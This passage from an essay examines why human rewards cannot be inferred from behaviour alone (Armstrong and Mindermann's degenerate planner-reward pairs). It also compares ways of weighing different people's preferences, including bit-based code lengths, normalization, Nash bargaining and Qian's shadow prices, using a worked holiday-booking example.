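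The first pair is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate. In the second row the agent wants nothing, in the third it never makes a mistake, and in the fourth it makes only mistakes. The last pair reverses both the true planner and the true reward. A helper could justify any action using one of these five pairs.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Occam's razor would solve the problem if the true pair were clearly the shortest. But anyone who has a pair that fits can apply its planner to its reward and obtain π, and from π a short program can build each degenerate pair. To build the third row, for instance, it needs only the rule "give 1 for the action that π takes" and a planner that searches for the largest number. If these conversions take at most c bits, then

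K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the shortest. The degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the minimum.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true pair may be considerably longer. A description of human planning has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and may change their minds when the order of the questions changes. The policy contains none of this information, so the true pair has to add it.

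The reversed pair is a problem even without that argument. Reversing both planner and reward takes only a short program, so the description in the last row is about as long as the one in the first, and we can't use Occam's razor to tell whether an agent pursues A or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score couldn't distinguish the two either.

The proof works only in a language in which the conversions are short. A language could use the single digit 0 for the true pair, but designing it would require already knowing which pair is true. Other repairs also fail. Armstrong and Mindermann show that adding computing time to the length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum, at least if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the length of the reward favours the agent that wants nothing, and limiting only the length of the planner favours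 the agent that never errs. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally long would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

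The usual assumption is that people choose by a softmax with a positive inverse temperature. This excludes the reversed pair, because better options are always more likely to be chosen. But it also treats mistakes as random, so if an agent mistakenly chose B whenever it was tired, an observer using this assumption would conclude that it prefers B at those times.

Weaker assumptions allow for particular biases. Some researchers infer a person's preferences together with how strongly the person favours the near future. Others let a program learn the planner, starting from an approximately rational one and adjusting it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

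*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post, proposes that only a few quantities drive human behaviour, because evolution had to control it through a few simple channels. By a standard formula, about 20 billion examples of behaviour would be enough to learn a reward that depends on 1,000 features, and around 200 times fewer would be enough if it depended on ten, though even fewer might do in either case. A reward with few features may still need a long description. A commenter pointed out that a language model may represent elephants by a single direction among its internal numbers, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. The reversed planner and reward also fit the behaviour as well as the originals, whether the reward depends on ten features or 1,000.

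One could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

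If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when her chances were high or when they were low. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the code refer to, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

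## Comparing and adding the values of different agents

Even if we know exactly what two people want, we still need a way to weigh one person's wants against the other's. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes adding up everyone's utilities and picking the option with the largest sum as the most commonly accepted way to find a compromise. But multiplying one person's utilities by a thousand makes her count a thousand times as much in the sum, even though her preferences haven't changed. The sum is therefore undefined until someone chooses a scale for each person. If bits were a common unit of value, they might make that choice unnecessary.

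### One holiday for two people

Suppose a machine has to book a holiday for Ann and Ben to take together. The first two rows of the table give their utilities on scales from 0 to 1. The other rows give the corresponding code lengths under Wentworth's method, which requires specifying the number of bits per unit of utility (the inverse temperature of the softmax).

| | Sea | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
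| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann's code length, 1 bit per unit | 1.21 | 1.51 | 2.21 |
| Ben's code length, 1 bit per unit | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| Ben's code length, 3 bits per unit | 3.56 | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| Total, both at 1 bit per unit | 3.35 | 3.15 | 3.35 |
| Total, Ann at 1 and Ben at 3 | 4.77 | 3.57 | 2.77 |

At one bit per unit for both people, the city has the shortest total description. If Ben's rate rises to three bits per unit, the mountains have the shortest, even though his preferences haven't changed. If Ann's rate is three bits per unit and Ben's is one, the sea has the shortest. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, and the city has the shortest total description when Ben's rate is between 0.6 and 1.4 times Ann's. Preferences don't determine this ratio, just as they don't determine the scales of the original utilities.

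An observer could estimate the rates from how consistently each person chooses when alone. At one bit per unit, Ann would pick the sea 43% of the time, while at three bits per unit, Ben would pick the mountains 68% of the time. But weighting people by these rates would favour Ben because he chooses more consistently. Someone who chooses absent-mindedly would count for less, however much the result matters to her.

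Optimization power needs no such rate, because it depends only on how likely the baseline was to do at least as well. The next table adds up Ann's and Ben's scores for three baselines.

| Baseline chances of sea, city and mountains | Sea | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 3.32 | 1.47 | 0.74 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 1.15 | 1.72 | 1.15 |

Each baseline leads to a different result. In the first row, the city has the lowest total. It would still have the lowest total if both people liked it almost as much as their favourite, because the measure ignores strength of preference. In the second row, the sea has the highest total because Ann and Ben would seldom have gone there anyway, so Ann's favourite scores 3.32 bits and Ben's only 0.74.

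Adding up these scores therefore favours people with unusual wishes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mentions someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. If she would almost certainly watch it anyway, her contentment scores almost nothing. A machine that maximized the total could then stop her watching television to raise someone else's score slightly.

### Giving each person an equal say

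A normalization is a rule for setting each person's scale. Range normalization assigns a utility of 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Ann's and Ben's utilities are already scaled this way, and they add up to 1.2 for the city and 1 for each of the other trips.

The result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the machine also considers a cruise, which Ann likes as little as the mountains and Ben rates at −4 on his original scale. Ben's utilities now have a range of 5, so rescaling turns his values for sea, city and mountains into 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The totals become 1.8, 1.6 and 1, so adding an option that nobody wanted makes the machine book the sea instead of the city. Ben could get the city back by pretending that he dislikes the cruise no more than the sea. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* makes the general point that no such normalization is immune to lying,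 unless it follows only one person's preferences or accepts results that could be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares rules of this kind, mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same mathematics. In one case, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. Range normalization treats a lie under the second theory as equal in badness to forcing ten billion people to live in agony under the first. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

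The problem is that range normalization uses only the two extremes. Suppose one person finds half of all options fine and the other half unacceptable, while another is indifferent among 98%, finds 1% much better and 1% much worse. On 0-to-1 scales, their utilities have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.071. Variance normalization makes the standard deviations equal, so the second person's weight relative to the first is about seven times what it is under range normalization.

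Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalization as the rule that gives everyone an equal say. They treat a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. If a person is indifferent between all the options, their point is on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and adding their utilities to a sum doesn't change how it ranks the options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a person's say by the distance of their point from this line. The nearest point on the line has all its coordinates equal to the person's mean utility, so the straight-line distance is √n times the standard deviation, and an equal say requires equal variances.

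If distance instead means the largest difference in any one coordinate, it equals half the range, and the same argument leads to range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously correct. Their second argument, which draws on voting theory, is that a tiny increase in anyone's weight should improve the expected result by the same amount on that person's own normalized scale. They prove that only variance normalization achieves this.

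Variance normalization also needs a probability for each option, since an average depends on what it includes. If the three original trips are equally weighted, it selects the city, but adding the cruise changes the choice to the sea here too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize once, over all the sets of options the decision-maker might face. This lets a decision matter a lot to one person and little to another. It also avoids choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, which can happen when each decision is normalized separately. But it is harder to use, because the decision-maker has to know roughly where an option stands among all the options that could come up.

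The paper leaves open whether normalized utilities truly compare how much different agents care or are only a fair way to share influence. The second reading is more plausible for comparisons between people. If Ann cared intensely about every holiday and Ben hardly cared about any, their normalized utilities could be the same as if they cared equally. Giving them an equal say may still be fair.

### Multiplying gains

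Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, avoided choosing scales in advance. He set each person's utility at zero for the case in which the two don't cooperate, and looked for the bargain with the largest product of gains. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

log₂(u_A − d_A) + log₂(u_B − d_B),

where d is each person's utility without an agreement. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by three, including d_B, adds log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, to the total for every option that leaves both people better off. The differences between options stay the same. This is a sum of two people's values in bits that doesn't depend on either person's scale, with one bit for each doubling of a person's gain.

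In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product of their gains is 60. Multiplying Jack's utilities by ten would not change which bargain is best by this measure. The sum of utilities, however, would then be largest if Jack got everything except perhaps the pen, which would be worth the same to both.

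Nash derived the rule from conditions on a fair bargain. Two people in symmetrical positions should gain equally, no other bargain should be better for both, and removing options they wouldn't have chosen should make no difference. His proof rescales the utilities so that the bargain with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No other bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it into the first bargain would raise the product above 1. On these scales, the first bargain has the largest product, the largest sum and equal gains. Nash's rule therefore fixes the ratio between two people's scales, but the ratio depends on which bargains are available.

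The best choice also depends on what happens without an agreement. If Ann and Ben would otherwise stay at home, which each considers as bad as their worst trip, the best choice is the city, with a product of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. But if staying at home has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, the best choice is a lottery with a one-third chance of the sea and a two-thirds chance of the city. Ann gets more of what she wants because failing to agree would be less bad for her. This may predict well how they would bargain, but it is a doubtful way to decide whose wishes matter more.

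*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) applied Nash's bargaining rule to a whole society. It measured each person's gain from an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone, instead of from the outcome of a failed bargain. *Bentham or Nash?* (Ng, 1981) objected that a barely perceptible change for someone close to the origin could outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, raising one person's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 adds one bit, which offsets a fall in another's from 0.8 to 0.4.

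Garrabrant, who proposed the least-disturbance measure, groups Nash bargaining with Kelly betting in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a name he uses for techniques that tend to maximize an expected logarithm. Kelly's bettor averages the logarithm of wealth over possible results, while Nash bargaining averages over people, as if the decision-maker didn't know which of them they would turn out to be. Equal chances of being each person give Nash's original rule. Unequal chances give some people more weight, and those chances also have to come from somewhere other than the utilities.

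The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Changes to one person's utilities that don't affect the choice | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adding code lengths | Adding a constant | Bits per unit of utility for each person |
| Adding optimization power | Any change that keeps the order | A baseline distribution |
| Range normalization | Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant | A list of options |
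| Variance normalization | Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant | A list of options and a probability for each |
| Nash bargaining | Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant, if the zero point changes too | A zero point |

Insensitivity to scale is an advantage only if the scales carry no information about how much each person gains. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) points out that Nash's requirement becomes questionable when a welfare function is given from outside. If we already knew that Ben would suffer ten times as much as Ann from a bad holiday, we would have a reason to use that fact.

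### How much room an agent leaves for others

Bits are more useful for comparing how small a share of possible outcomes would satisfy each agent. For example, 20 independent switches might each be equally likely to be at A or B. Ann is satisfied if three particular switches are at A, which is true of one arrangement in eight, so satisfying her takes 3 bits. Ben is satisfied if five other switches are at A, which takes 5 bits. Satisfying both takes 8 bits and leaves 12 switches for everyone else.

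The bits add up because the two wishes concern different switches. If Ben's five included Ann's three, satisfying both would take only 5 bits. If he wanted one of her three at B, no arrangement would satisfy them both. In general,

bits for both = bits for Ann + bits for Ben − log₂ [P(both) / (P(Ann) · P(Ben))],

where P is the baseline probability that a random outcome satisfies the people named. The last term is positive if their wishes tend to go together and negative if they conflict.

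There is also a limit on how much Ben loses by meeting Ann's demands when his ranking is unrelated to hers. If all outcomes are equally likely and she accepts a share s of them, the best outcome left for him has an average rank of at most 1/s in his own order. He therefore loses at most −log₂ s bits of optimization power on average, or 0.415 bits if she accepts three outcomes in four. This supports Wentworth's remark that others give up little by letting an agent with such a large target reach it.

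However, the limit concerns how far Ben has to go down his list, and his second choice could be almost as good as his first or could kill him. The limit also fails when people compete for the same thing. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and each has an even chance of getting it, each patient's wish takes a single bit, but the other patient may die if it is granted. Somebody who wants 1,000 unused pixels in a particular pattern may need 1,000 bits without anyone else losing anything.

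### A price instead of a common scale

Cheng Qian concedes in *A Mathematical Theory of Value* that the values of agents with different goals cannot be compared on one scale, and proposes that such agents coordinate through a price on a shared resource. Under Qian's logarithmic measure, an agent that divides its budget in the best way gains K/E from each small additional unit of the resource, where K is the total weight of its goals and E is its budget. Qian calls K/E the agent's shadow price and expects two agents to trade until their shadow prices are equal, at which point they would share a price that belongs to neither agent's own scale.

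But K has no fixed unit. If Ann and Ben share ten units of the resource and each has a total weight of 1, equalizing their shadow prices gives them five units each. Tripling all of Ann's weights doesn't change how she would divide a budget, but it changes the split to 7.5 units for Ann and 2.5 for Ben. Equalizing K/E therefore requires the comparison between agents that Qian wanted to avoid. Ben would also have no reason to give up 2.5 units unless he got something in return.

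A market with two goods avoids the problem of scale, because each person compares one good with the other. Suppose medicine and wine are for sale. Ann's weights are 0.9 for medicine and 0.1 for wine, and Ben's are the reverse, so by Qian's formula Ann spends 90% of her money on medicine and Ben spends 10% of his. Multiplying either person's weights by a constant doesn't change these shares.

If Ann and Ben have $500 each, Ann spends $450 on medicine and Ben spends $50. The ten doses cost $50 each, and Ann gets nine. If Ann instead has $10 and Ben has $990, with the same preferences, she spends $9 and he spends $99. The price falls to $10.80, and Ann gets less than one dose. Her shadow price, K/E, is now 50 times as high, which reflects how badly she needs money by her own standards. But the price of medicine falls because she can't pay. The market price depends on needs only to the extent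 that people have the money to act on them.

Qian's pricing tests don't address this difficulty, because the models they compare all had the same goal of giving the correct answers. In the first test, weighting the four models by price gave a growth of 1.328 nats per question, slightly more than equal weights (1.315) but less than the best model alone. Such a test can help an engineer choose a model.

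Measuring two people's preferences in bits gives them a shared unit, but it does not show whether a bit matters equally to both. Dollars have the same limitation. Ann and Ben both count their money in dollars, but a dollar matters far more to Ann when she has only ten. A machine that has to choose between two people therefore still needs a separate judgement about how much each person's preferences should count.
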